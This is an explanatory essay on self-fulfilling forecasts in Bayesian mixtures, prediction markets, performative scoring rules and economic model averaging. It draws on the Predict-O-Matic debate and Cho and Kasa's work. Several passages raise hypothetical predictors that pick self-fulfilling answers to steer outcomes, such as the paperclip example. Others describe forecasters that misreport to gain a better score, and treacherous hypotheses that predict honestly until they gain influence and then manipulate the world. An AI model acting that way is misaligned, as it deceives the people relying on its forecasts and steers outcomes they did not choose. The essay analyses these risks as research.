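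The price then carries almost no information about the outcome. It reflects Alice's real estimate only if Bob is very unlikely to trade, because he will then probably vote honestly. In one case that Chakraborty and Das work out, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information favours the candidate, and the price reflects her estimate only if the chance that Bob trades is below about 5%.

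An outsider with a good model of honest voters would lose money to Alice and Bob, even if the model had been right about every earlier vote. The bound on an accurate trader's losses applies only to a trader whose probabilities are right given everything the other bets reveal. When the other bettors also cast the votes, their bets reveal how they plan to vote, and the trader's probabilities have to take that into account.

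## A Bayesian forecaster whose predictions come true

In 2019 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published the short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a company whose machine answers any question about the future. People act on the answers, so the answers affect what happens. An intern argues that several answers might each come true if the machine gave them, and that it would have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician doubts that the machine would choose at all, since its answers could just as easily cycle. Demski intended none of the characters to be fully right.

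Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, described a simple version of this problem in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John Maxwell, 2019), a reply to the story. On each round, a predictor outputs A or B. If it outputs A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. If it outputs B, B always happens. The predictor is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, the rounds are independent draws with some fixed probability of A, regardless of what the predictor outputs.

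Kosoy's predictor samples its output by picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to the weights, then picking an outcome at random from that hypothesis. A predictor of a long text, such as a future president's inauguration speech, could not list a probability for every possible text, and the most likely one might be very atypical.

### Drifting to B, extremely slowly

Kosoy shows that the predictor ends up outputting B essentially all the time. Suppose it settled on outputting B in a fraction f of rounds, with f below one. B would then happen in all of those rounds and in 1% of the others, so its frequency would be slightly above f. Updating on these outcomes would raise the predictor's forecast of B, so it can settle only at f = 1. The argument requires only that the prior give some weight to every interval of probabilities.

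The drift is so slow, however, that nobody would ever see it finish. Suppose the prior is spread evenly over all probabilities from zero to one. After n rounds in which A has happened a times, the forecast of A is (a + 1) ÷ (n + 2), and A happens next with 0.99 times that probability. Therefore

expected new value of (a + 1) = (a + 1) × [1 + 0.99 ÷ (n + 2)]

Over many rounds, these factors multiply so that a + 1 grows like n^0.99 on average. Dividing by n shows that the forecast of A falls like n^−0.01. Halving the forecast therefore takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as many rounds.

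| Rounds | Average forecast of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 1 million | 0.44 |
| 10¹² | 0.38 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.25 |

A predictor that had made one prediction every second since the Big Bang would still give A an average probability of about 0.34.

Individual runs differ greatly from this average. If outputting A made A certain, the model would be equivalent to the urn from Massari's market, known as a Pólya urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Each colour's share settles down in every run, but if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. Early draws affect the final share most. If the urn has equal numbers of each colour after 100 draws, the final share is within about ten percentage points of a half in 95% of runs.

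Kosoy's model is a Pólya urn, except that one in a hundred draws of A adds a ball for B. After a million rounds, the forecasts in different runs would be spread almost evenly from zero to a little under 0.9. Someone who studied a single run might see A happening at a steady rate of 70% and a predictor that forecast it well. They would have little reason to suspect that different outcomes in the first few dozen rounds could have led to a rate of 20%. The hypothesis that A never happens is the only one that would be exactly right if it dominated, but it loses all its weight the first time A happens.

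### A correct hypothesis that cannot grow

Suppose now that the system publishes a probability instead of a sampled outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a linear model of feedback:

probability of the outcome = α × forecast + (1 − α) × p

Here p is the outcome's probability if the forecast has no effect, and α is the strength of the feedback, from zero to one. Kosoy's model also has this form, with α = 0.99 and p = 0.

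Let p be 0.5, and let the mixture contain two hypotheses. The first gives the outcome a probability of 0.5 and starts with very little weight. The second gives it 0.9 and starts with nearly all the weight. The first hypothesis matches the probability the outcome would have without the forecast. It is also accurate when it dominates the mixture, because a forecast of 0.5 makes the real probability 0.5. This is the only fixed point for any α below one.

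Each time the outcome happens, the ratio of the small hypothesis's weight to its rival's changes by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.9. Each time it fails to happen, the ratio changes by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. If the outcome happens with probability q, the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio is

(1 − q) × ln 5 − q × ln 1.8

This is positive only if q is below ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 1.8) ≈ 0.7325. While the rival dominates, the forecast is about 0.9, so q is about 0.5 + 0.4α. The small hypothesis therefore grows from a low weight only if α is below about 0.58.

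Above that value, it needs a large enough initial weight. A weight of w lowers the forecast to 0.9 − 0.4w, which also lowers q. At α = 0.8, q falls to 0.7325 when the forecast is about 0.79, which requires a weight of about 0.27.

| α | Outcome rate while the rival dominates | Change in log weight ratio per round | Starting weight the 0.5 hypothesis needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.51 | any |
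| 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.07 | any |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.37 | 0.42 |

At α = 0.5, a hypothesis that starts with a weight of one in a million catches up with its rival in about 170 rounds, but at α = 0.8 it loses nine tenths of its weight every 12 rounds.

The rival that wins at α = 0.8 stays wrong permanently, because it gives a probability of 0.9 while the outcome happens 82% of the time. The feedback moves the outcome most of the way to the rival's forecast, which makes the rival less wrong than a hypothesis at 0.5. In the bank, each of the two flat models' predictions came true when the bank followed that model, so whichever model won was right about its own loans.

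These thresholds describe the average direction of change, and luck can overcome it. At α = 0.8, a run of early failures carries the hypothesis that starts at one in a million to victory in roughly two runs out of a thousand. The case α = 1 has an exact answer. The outcome then follows the mixture's own forecast m, so a hypothesis with weight w that gives outcome x a probability of p(x) has

expected new weight = sum of [m(x) × w × p(x) ÷ m(x)] = w

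Each hypothesis's weight stays the same on average, and one of the two must eventually take over, so each takes over with a probability equal to its starting weight. More generally, when a mixture's forecasts fully determine its data, the hypothesis that the data end up favoring is a random draw from the mixture's prior.

The rival also wins at α = 0.8 only if there are few alternatives. A hypothesis at 0.82 would beat the one at 0.9. Once it dominated, the outcome rate would fall to 0.756, which would favour a hypothesis at 0.756, and so on down towards 0.5. A mixture that covers every probability converges to 0.5, but its distance from 0.5 shrinks only like n^−(1−α), by the same calculation as in Kosoy's model. At α = 0.8, halving that distance takes 32 times as many rounds. A mixture that forecast 0.9 after 100 rounds would typically still forecast about 0.6 after 100,000.

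### Adding a hypothesis that describes the loop

A third hypothesis could describe the feedback. At α = 0.8, it gives the outcome a probability of 0.8 × m + 0.1, where m is the forecast the mixture is about to publish. Since m includes this hypothesis's contribution, the system has to find m by solving a linear equation, which has exactly one solution.

This hypothesis is conditionally accurate, so the supermartingale bound applies to it whichever component dominates. It also gains weight when it starts out rare. While the 0.9 hypothesis dominates, the new one correctly predicts 0.82 and gains 0.029 nats per round. Starting from one in a million, it reaches even odds after about 440 rounds. As its weight grows, the forecast falls, which lowers the outcome rate and makes the 0.9 hypothesis lose weight faster. The forecast and the outcome rate both end up at 0.5.

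The hypothesis that always gave 0.5 barely benefits from this. While the 0.9 hypothesis dominated, the 0.5 hypothesis made much worse forecasts than the new hypothesis, and its weight typically fell by dozens of orders of magnitude. Once the system's forecast reaches 0.5, the 0.5 hypothesis and the new one make identical predictions, so the 0.5 hypothesis survives but has no influence on the system's forecasts, which now match its own.

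### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some forecasts make themselves less likely to come true, which corresponds to a negative α in the linear model. If p is 0.5 and α is −0.5, a forecast of 0.9 lowers the outcome's probability to 0.3. The hypothesis at 0.5 then gains 0.95 nats per round and goes from one in a million to even odds in about 15 rounds. Without feedback, it would need about 27 rounds.

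Negative feedback also protects wrong hypotheses, provided they are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose α is −0.8 and the only two hypotheses put the probability at 0.1 and 0.9. Whenever one dominates, outcomes tend to favour the other, so neither can vanish. The average forecast over a long run is about right, but individual forecasts are poor. Each outcome changes the odds between the hypotheses ninefold, so the forecast keeps jumping between 0.5 and values such as 0.18 and 0.82. When the forecast is 0.82, the real probability is about 0.24.

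Chan also analyses a milder case, in which only extreme forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely. If forecasters are nearly certain that a candidate will win, some supporters may not bother to vote. In Chan's formula, a candidate who would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published a forecast wins with probability only 0.64 after a forecast of 0.9. The fixed point, where the forecast matches the resulting probability, is about 0.78. A hypothesis that gives 0.78 starts with little weight but gains on one that gives 0.9, because 0.78 is closer to 0.64. Once it dominates, its forecast is exactly right.

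A fixed point always exists if the probability of the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a case where the probability jumps instead. A man called Bob acts to falsify any prediction he sees, so he does something if he hears that he probably won't, and doesn't if he hears that he probably will. A mixture that learns from frequencies would settle near 50%, although the forecast Bob sees determines each of his choices.

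A hypothesis that describes Bob's rule correctly would gain weight quickly. Once it has more than half the weight, the mixture predicts that Bob will probably refuse after any forecast of at least 50% and probably go ahead after any lower one. No forecast the system announces can then match its own prediction. The hypothesis can still take over, because it correctly predicts what Bob does after each announcement.

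### Reaching fixed points without looking for them

Demski's story started a debate about whether a predictor would steer towards self-fulfilling answers if nobody had designed it to. Maxwell argued that by default it would not, because a machine learning system treats data about itself like any other data and cannot use its answer as an input while still working it out. Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued but realises that saying so would make investors sell. The analyst therefore looks for a column that would still be true after publication, an extra step that an ordinary predictor does not need.

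Evan Hubinger disagreed because he thought training favours simple models. He argued that a predictor has to model itself if its data contain enough information about it. Reusing the machinery that produces its predictions is simpler than storing a second copy in its model of the world, so Hubinger expected the predictor to identify with its model of itself. Maxwell replied that a file compressor gets no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger answered that in a system like GPT-2, training produces the prediction machinery itself, so the preference for simplicity applies to that machinery too. They did not reach agreement.

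Kosoy's model makes this dispute look less important, because none of its hypotheses refers to the predictor and the forecasts still drift to a fixed point. In a similar example from Demski, somebody often asks a machine what they will do next, and tends to follow its answer if they can see how. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its answers become easier to follow. This process reaches a fixed point even though neither the person nor the machine searches for one. A machine good enough to anticipate the process can go straight to the fixed point. Demski also thought other systems might give inconsistent answers for ever.

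Lukas Finnveden traced much of the disagreement to the training data. He agreed with Maxwell that a predictor would probably not seek fixed points if it learns from a fixed set of past events and then stops learning, because its answers cannot affect its score. But if it keeps learning from events that its answers influence, training favours versions whose answers come true. Maxwell eventually accepted this for predictors rewarded for correctly predicting a future that their answers affect, and explained that he had been thinking of predictors trained only on past events.

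Later work supports Finnveden's distinction but adds another. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of learning from outcomes that the forecasts influence. In ordinary gradient training, each step moves the forecast towards whatever would have scored better on the outcome that occurred, ignoring the forecast's part in causing that outcome. If such training converges, it converges to a fixed point. A trial-and-error method instead credits each forecast with the outcomes it brought about, so it ends up with the highest-scoring forecast, which is usually not a fixed point. An algorithm that "just tries things until something works" would therefore probably look for high scores, rather than for fixed points as Finnveden had expected.

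Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, with gradient training, the starting point determines which fixed point the predictor reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, when readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. In their formula, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. A forecast of 0.55 makes the actual probability of a run 0.54, and a forecast of 0.65 makes it 0.66. A predictor that starts just below 0.6 therefore drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts just above drifts up to 0.9. The forecasts end up accurate either way, but the bank is much safer at 0.1.

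Maxwell later described other routes to fixed points in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. A predictor might treat some machine, possibly itself, as always right. If it revises its predictions about the future until they are consistent, it will keep adjusting that machine's forecast until the forecast comes true. Or the operators might ask the same question repeatedly while the predictor takes its previous answer into account each time. Two predictors with no model of themselves could also reach a fixed point by reacting to each other.

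A hypothesis can also become accurate because the system believes it. A commenter called Bunthut won Maxwell's prize with an example in which a predictor believes that the box on the desk, which is the predictor itself, always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Asked how likely some digital records are to survive, the predictor reasons that a low estimate would discourage the owner from protecting them and lead to more use of paper. It therefore gives the lowest estimate that would come true, which then comes true. Like the bank's 30% model, the hypothesis about the box is accurate when dominant, but it predicts the system's own behaviour.

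Kosoy raised the more worrying possibility that some hypotheses in a very rich mixture might describe agents with their own goals. Such an agent could predict honestly until its hypothesis had enough weight, and then make a prediction designed to change the world in its favour. The hypothesis would gain weight if that prediction was self-fulfilling and lose weight if it failed, though perhaps too late. Bayes' rule doesn't distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from ordinary accurate ones, because it only compares probabilities with outcomes.

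### Rewarding a forecaster who has influence

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasters so that they get their best expected score by reporting their real beliefs. Log loss and squared error, used as penalties, are both proper scoring rules. The guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome.

In the linear model, suppose α is 0.4 and p is 0.6. The honest report is 0.6, which is also the fixed point, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecaster who reports 0.8 raises the real probability to 0.68 and expects a squared error of 0.232. The report is less accurate, but the outcome is easier to predict, and the second effect is larger. At α = 0.5, the forecaster would minimize expected squared error by reporting 1, although the outcome would happen only 80% of the time.

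To see how the choice of rule matters, write G(r) for the expected score of a forecaster who reports r when r is the real probability. For any proper rule, G is a convex function, and a forecaster who reports r when the real probability is q expects

G(r) + G′(r) × (q − r)

If q changes with r at a rate of α, then setting the derivative to zero gives the error in the best report:

r − q = α × G′(r) ÷ G″(r)

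For the squared-error rule, G′/G″ equals r − ½. A report of 0.8 at α = 0.4 is therefore off by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, as in the example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the feedback varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it is zero or one.

For yes-or-no events, however, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. If G′(r) is e^(Kr), the ratio G′ ÷ G″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most α/K. But the stakes become very uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point at α = 0.8, K has to be 80, and a small misreport is then penalized about 600,000 times as heavily near a probability of ⅔ as near ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. A human forecaster would have little reason to care about half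 of the questions, and a machine trained on such a score might learn almost nothing from them.

The rule also gives the forecaster preferences among fixed points. In the bank-run example, a squared-error penalty is higher at 0.6 than at 0.1 or 0.9, because outcomes are harder to predict at 0.6. The penalty is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecaster who cares only about this score has no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one.

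With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For any limit on the forecaster's influence, there is a minimum error that every rule allows in some environment, and when the influence is weak, this minimum is at least proportional to it. Adding a third outcome turns the set of possible reports from a line into a triangle, and every rule has curves in that triangle along which each report would earn the same score if it were true. The proof constructs an environment in which moving the report along such a curve, away from the truth, makes the real outcomes more favourable to the forecaster. In simulations with five outcomes and the squared-error rule, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities.

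Chan considers fining forecasters whom an audit catches misreporting. Larger fines bring reports closer to the truth, but under a proper scoring rule no fine makes the honest report exactly optimal unless p is 0, ½ or 1. Combining the fine with a flat salary does make it optimal. But the auditor then has to know what the probability would have been without the forecast, and it is unclear what a fine would mean for a machine.

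Forecasters with little influence have much less reason to misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a market whose forecast is the weighted average of its traders' reports, in which every trader knows how the world reacts to that average. At equilibrium, a trader with weight w has an error of w × α × G′ ÷ G″, so a trader with a thousandth of the weight has a thousandth of a sole forecaster's incentive to misreport. If one trader has a very large weight, the small traders' reports can be more accurate than the market's own forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse only a single round and leave open what happens when the traders predict repeatedly. A large trader who expected to lose weight to more accurate rivals might then behave differently.

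Other researchers have tried to remove the influence, for example by asking for predictions about a world in which nobody sees the forecast. This can allow the small hypothesis, which predicts 0.5, to survive. Suppose that α is 0.8 and the system hides its forecast on randomly chosen rounds, where the outcome then happens with probability 0.5. If the system scores every round, it has to hide about 27% of its forecasts for the small hypothesis to grow from a very small weight. If it scores only the hidden rounds, the small hypothesis gains 0.51 nats per hidden round on average, so it needs about 27 hidden rounds to go from one in a million to even odds. With one round in a hundred hidden, that takes about 2,700 rounds.

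The method works here because the probability without a forecast is also the fixed point. But in Chan's election example, the hidden rounds would favour the hypothesis that gives the candidate a 90% chance, and publishing that forecast would reduce the chance to 64%.

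## An economic forecaster who averages two models

In most of the examples so far, a wrong hypothesis could win through its forecasts' influence on the outcomes only if it started with a lot of weight. In *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging*, Cho and Kasa (2016; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017) describe a wrong model that can start with almost no weight and still replace a model that would have been right if the system had kept using it. The title refers to the saying that bad money drives out good.

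A policymaker has to forecast the price of an asset and consults two forecasters. One uses a model in which the relationship between dividends and the price is constant, and the other uses a model in which it drifts over time. The economy's structure is in fact constant, but the policymaker isn't sure of this and averages the two forecasts, with weights that follow Bayes' rule. The price depends on the averaged forecast. Cho and Kasa conclude that if this feedback is strong and the assumed drift is small, the drifting model eventually has a weight close to one almost all the time, however small its prior probability.

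### The price and the two learning rules

The price obeys a standard equation from finance:

price = δ × dividend + α × forecast of the next price + random shock

Here α is a discount factor, which measures how much a buyer today cares about tomorrow's price. Each dividend is ρ times the previous one plus its own shock. In their simulations, Cho and Kasa set α to 0.96, ρ to 0.99 and the variance of each shock to 1.

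Both forecasters model the price as a coefficient times the dividend, plus noise. Call their estimates of the coefficient b₀ for the constant model and b₁ for the drifting one, and let w be the drifting model's weight. The policymaker then uses

averaged coefficient b = w × b₁ + (1 − w) × b₀

forecast of the next price = ρ × b × dividend

Putting this forecast into the price equation gives an actual coefficient of δ + αρ × b. Cho and Kasa choose δ so that the fixed point is one, which makes

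actual coefficient ≈ 0.05 + 0.95 × b

This is the linear feedback from the previous section, with a strength of 0.95 and applied to a coefficient instead of a probability. If the policymaker uses 1.2, the actual coefficient becomes 1.19. Economists call the fixed point at one the *rational expectations equilibrium*.

After each price, both forecasters correct their estimates in the direction of their latest error:

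new estimate = old estimate + (g ÷ M) × dividend × (price − old estimate × dividend)

M is the average squared dividend, about 50 here, and g is the *gain*, which sets how strongly new data affect the estimate. The constant model's gain is about 1/n after n periods, so its estimate behaves like an average over the whole record. The drifting model's gain settles at a fixed value such as 0.07, so prices from more than a few dozen periods ago have little effect on its estimate. A forecaster who expects more drift uses a larger gain.

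The policymaker updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Because prices vary continuously, the rule uses the height of each model's bell curve at the observed price instead of a probability. Each curve is centred on the model's forecast, and its variance is the model's mean squared forecast error.

### Each model forecasts better when it dominates

Suppose the constant model's estimate has settled at 1, while the drifting model's has moved to 1.2. The policymaker's weights determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

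| Weight of the drifting model | Actual coefficient | Constant model's error | Drifting model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 1.048 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 1.095 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 0.75 | 1.143 | 0.143 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 1.190 | 0.190 | 0.010 |

In general, if the drifting estimate is off by e, the actual coefficient moves by αρw × e. The constant model is then off by that amount, and the drifting model by the remaining (1 − αρw) × e. The drifting model is more accurate when αρw is above one half, or equivalently when w is above 1/(2αρ), which is about 0.53 with these parameters.

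Feedback also makes the drifting model's estimate vary more. New prices pull an estimate of 1.2 back towards 1 when the policymaker ignores the drifting model, but only towards 1.19 when the policymaker follows it. Because this pull is about 20 times weaker, the variance of the estimate is about 20 times larger. The drifting model therefore makes the price more volatile, and it can track most of the movement because its own estimate causes that movement. The constant model can't track it, because after 1,000 periods each new price has a weight of only about a thousandth in its estimate.

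So far, the two models resemble the bank's two flat models of default, where the one that started with more weight won. Weights near zero and near one are both stable here, so a drifting model that starts with a weight of one in a million should lose. Cho and Kasa's argument depends on how easily each model can lose its lead through bad luck.

### How a rare run of shocks gives the drifting model a foothold

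While the constant model dominates, the changes in the drifting model's coefficient estimate are pure noise and reduce its weight. But the constant model estimates its coefficient from the same noisy prices, and an unusual run of shocks can push that estimate away from one.

Suppose the constant model's estimate reaches 1.3. The price responds, and the actual coefficient becomes about 1.285, so the constant model is off by 0.015. The drifting model adjusts quickly, and its estimate is soon centred on 1.285. If that estimate typically wanders by 0.01 around 1.285, the drifting model now forecasts better than the constant model. In general, the constant model loses its advantage when its estimate is further from the equilibrium value than 1/(1 − αρ), or about 20, times the drifting estimate's typical wandering.

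Such an error also shrinks slowly, roughly like n^−0.05 by the same calculation as for Kosoy's predictor, so halving it takes about a million times as many periods. In the example, the drifting model gains around 0.003 nats per period on average. If the constant model's estimate stayed at 1.3, a drifting model with a weight of one in a million would reach even odds after about 4,500 periods. Its own volatility would then help it gain the remaining weight.

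The three quantities move at different speeds. The drifting estimate adjusts within dozens of periods, and the constant estimate adjusts over the whole record. When the weight is close to zero or one, it moves more slowly than either estimate, because even doubling a weight of one in a million hardly changes the average. Cho and Kasa use these differences in speed to analyse each quantity while treating the slower ones as fixed.

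The constant model can also regain its lead if a long enough run of prices happens to suit it. Cho and Kasa argue that this is less likely than the takeover when the assumed drift is small. A smaller drift means less wandering, so a smaller mistake by the constant model is enough to give the drifting model an advantage.

Their theorem takes two limits in order. The first is the share of time that the weight spends near one over an infinitely long run, with the assumed drift held fixed. As the assumed drift then goes to zero, this share tends to one. The weight can still occasionally return to zero.

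The theorem gives no estimate of how long the drifting model would take to prevail from a small prior, and it could take a very long time. Each new shock moves the constant model's estimate less as the record grows, so the probability of a given large error falls exponentially with the length of the record. The drifting model's best chance comes early, when a few shocks can still produce an error that persists.

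### What the simulations found

Cho and Kasa ran simulations with three values for the variance that the drifting model assumes for each period's drift. When the drifting model dominated, the variance of prices was 93.3% higher than under the constant model for an assumed variance of 0.0005, 41.7% higher for 0.0001 and 13% higher for 0.00001. They calculated that the first two values correspond to gains of 0.07 and 0.03, which are typical of earlier empirical work.

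They describe the first result as a price variance nearly double its rational-expectations value, but the comparison probably leaves out the variance due to dividends. With their parameters, dividends alone give the price a variance of about 50, and the price shock adds one. By their approximation, drift in the estimate adds only about one more. This would roughly double the part of the variance that dividends don't explain, but raise the total by only a few per cent. The model may therefore explain less of the volatility of real asset markets than the near-doubling suggests.

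In 10,000 simulations of 2,000 periods each, the drifting model ended with the larger weight in more than 80% of runs when its assumed variance was 0.00001, but in about 60% when it was 0.0005. With the larger variance, the weight on the drifting model usually settled near zero or one by about period 500. With the smaller variance, it took longer to settle, and the constant model could regain weight more easily because the two models were so similar.

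These runs all started with a weight of 0.5, just below the tipping point of 0.53, so they don't test whether the drifting model can gain influence when it starts with little. But they show that either model can dominate for as long as most economists would have data. An economy's history would then partly determine whether it is calm or volatile over such a period. Cho and Kasa speculate that a financial crisis could make it volatile for a long time.

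As the assumed drift shrinks, the drifting model takes over more often, but the extra volatility it causes also shrinks towards zero. If the assumed drift is too large, the drifting model's forecasts are so noisy in calm periods that it has trouble displacing the constant model. The damaging cases involve intermediate drift, where the theorem gives less guidance and the outcome in the simulations was closer to a coin toss.

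Once the drifting model dominates, the data give neither forecaster much reason to change their mind. The drifting forecaster thinks the coefficient follows a random walk, when it actually returns slowly to one. The constant forecaster mistakes the coefficient's movements for ordinary noise. Standard tests have little power to detect either mistake, and *Model averaging and persistent disagreement* (Cho and Kasa, 2017) finds that detecting them would take centuries of data.

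### How strong the feedback has to be

The tipping point, 1/(2αρ), is below one only if the feedback, αρ, is above one half. If the feedback is weaker, the constant model forecasts better at every weight once its estimate has settled, so a lucky run can help the drifting model only temporarily. If the feedback is just above one half, the drifting model forecasts better only when it has nearly all the weight. The tipping point is 0.83 at αρ = 0.6 and 0.63 at αρ = 0.8, and it approaches one half as αρ approaches one.

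Cho and Kasa took their question from *Bayesian Model Averaging, Learning and Model Selection* (2012), by George Evans, Honkapohja, Sargent and a fourth author. It uses the *cobweb model*, in which producers decide how much to supply before they know the price, so the price depends on what they expected it to be. The producers average two models, one consistent with rational expectations and one with drifting parameters. Evans and his co-authors found that the producers end up selecting one of the two models, and that for some parameter values they select the drifting one. The selection depends largely on how strongly expectations feed back into prices.

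According to Cho and Kasa's summary of these simulations, the drifting model often came to dominate if the feedback was strong enough, even when the constant model started with significant weight. The earlier study offered conjectures about the cause but no formal proof. Cho and Kasa added the argument about rare shocks and extended the question to asset prices, which depend on expectations of the future.

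The comparison of errors suggests the same threshold in any linear model of this kind, including the cobweb. If the price moves by a fraction a of any change in the forecast, the drifting model forecasts better when a × w is above one half. But in the textbook cobweb, a is negative, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price. When the drifting estimate is too high, the actual coefficient moves in the opposite direction. This negative feedback makes the drifting model's error larger than the constant model's at every weight.

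### Was the losing model right?

The constant model is right about the economy's structure, because the parameters in the price equation never change. If the policymaker used only this model, its estimate would converge to one and its forecasts would be correct, although convergence would be extremely slow with feedback of 0.95.

But the model leaves out the policymaker. The actual coefficient is 0.05 + 0.95 × b, so it moves whenever the average b moves. While the drifting model has weight, a constant coefficient wrongly describes the prices the system observes. The constant model is therefore not conditionally accurate, and the supermartingale bound does not apply to it.

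A third model could use the whole price equation, including the policymaker's latest average. It would give the right coefficient at every weight, and the bound would apply to it. Its weight would also grow from a very low level, but slowly, because a drifting model that dominates the average predicts the prices it causes almost correctly. In the table's last row, the drifting model's error is only 0.010. With the parameters of the most volatile simulation, the third model would need on the order of 10,000 periods to go from one in a million to even odds. Once it dominated, the coefficient would return to one and stay there.

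The drifting model still dominates in the limit when the forecasters partly understand the feedback. In another version, Cho and Kasa let both forecasters know the policymaker's current weights and allow for each other's influence on the price. The constant forecaster assumes that the rival's coefficient jumps around a fixed average, while the drifting forecaster assumes that the rival's coefficient is constant. Both are somewhat wrong about how the other learns, and each can explain away evidence against their own view as the other's influence on the price. Economists call it a self-confirming or Berk-Nash equilibrium when wrong models persist because they fit the data.

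The policymaker might also use a single model and estimate how much drift there is. Cho and Kasa examine a simplified case in which the dividend never changes and every forecaster uses the same gain, and ask whether one forecaster could do better with a different gain. They find a stable equilibrium at a gain between 0.10 and 0.15, higher than the gain in their simulations. If everyone else expects the price to drift, a forecaster who expects less drift does worse. Their numerical method is poorly suited to finding an equilibrium with no drift, so their result doesn't rule one out.

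### Testing models instead of averaging them

Averaging compares the constant model with its rival on prices that the rival helped to create. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, instead study a policymaker who uses one model at a time and keeps testing whether its forecast errors look as they should if it were correct. The policymaker keeps a model that passes, even if another might forecast better. If the model fails, the policymaker picks a replacement at random, favouring models with better records.

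This procedure tests a model mainly on data that arise while the policymaker is using it. In the long run, the policymaker almost always uses the model least likely to fail its test under those conditions. A model that is accurate when dominant but would lose under averaging therefore has a much better chance of surviving under this procedure.

The main example comes from Thomas Sargent's account of inflation in the United States. A central bank wants both low inflation and low unemployment. In Sargent's model, only *unexpected* inflation reduces unemployment, so planning for higher inflation achieves nothing. But the bank's data show a correlation between inflation and unemployment, and if the bank treats this as a trade-off it can use, it ends up aiming for 5% inflation. A second model has no trade-off and recommends a target of zero, which is the best policy.

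Cho and Kasa simulated a bank that averaged these two models, starting with equal weights. The bank favoured the second model for a while, then settled permanently on the first. The first model forecasts better because it uses the correlation created by unexpected inflation. The second omits that effect, although it recommends the right target. When the bank faced the same shocks but tested its models instead of averaging them, it began with the first, rejected it after an unusual run of shocks, and switched to the second. Inflation then stayed at about zero.

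Cho and Kasa contrast this with a 2007 study by Timothy Cogley and colleagues, in which a central bank that averages similar models always learns the true one. In that study, the correct model includes the public's expectations of inflation, and the bank knows each model's parameters in advance. Cho and Kasa credit these two differences with removing the feedback that misleads the bank in their example.

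Testing has weaknesses too. James Bullard, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, pointed out in discussing an early version of the procedure that a policymaker may not notice that another model is better until the current one fails (Bullard 2006, *Discussion of In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa, "Learning and Model Validation"*). Testing can also keep a wrong model in use if its forecasts come true, as with the lending bank's 30% model. In a second example from Cho and Kasa, about how a central bank should interpret its data, testing leads the bank to the wrong model.

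Cho and Kasa write in their conclusion that the constant model of asset prices would prevail under testing, but their formal result is weaker. It implies that the policymaker uses each of the two models half the time as the assumed drift goes to zero. In 1,000 simulations of 1,000 periods each, the policymaker used the constant model most of the time at the largest drift they tried, and its share fell towards half as the drift shrank. This limit may matter little in practice, because the two models make almost the same forecasts when the drift is that small.

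Even without feedback, Bayesian model averaging puts all the weight on a single model in the long run because it assumes one of the models is true, as Diebold (2017) notes in *The Problem With Bayesian Model Averaging*. A forecaster who thinks every available model is wrong would usually prefer to keep a mixture. Feedback makes this worse, because the drifting model can gain all the weight by making prices harder for the constant model to forecast.

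## Decision makers with a wrong model and a correct rival model

Cho and Kasa's policymaker saw the same price whichever model it would have preferred to test, but most decision makers see less. A shop that charges a high price learns how many people buy at that price, but not how many would have bought at a lower one. The model used to set the price therefore also determines the evidence for or against its rivals.

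### A mistake that the seller never sees

Economists call one such situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player's strategy is the best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. The beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently, because the players never see that happen.

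For an example with one player, suppose a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are really 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. Random shocks with a variance of one affect sales each period. The seller wrongly believes that customers hardly care about price:

sales = level − 0.5 × price + shock

The seller doesn't know the level and starts with five equally likely values, from 7 to 11. The high price looks better at all of them, so the seller charges 10, sells about 2 units per period and soon concludes that the level is 7. According to this model, the low price would sell 6 units and bring in only 12. The model forecasts sales perfectly, but the seller keeps charging 10 and earns less than a third of what is possible.

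A correct rival model, in which sales are 42 − 4 × price, starts with a weight of one in a million. It also forecasts 2 sales at the high price. While the seller is still working out the level, the rival's weight grows by a factor of five at most, because the level of 7 had a probability of one fifth under the wrong model from the start. After that, the two models make the same forecasts for everything the seller sees, and the rival's weight stays at about five in a million.

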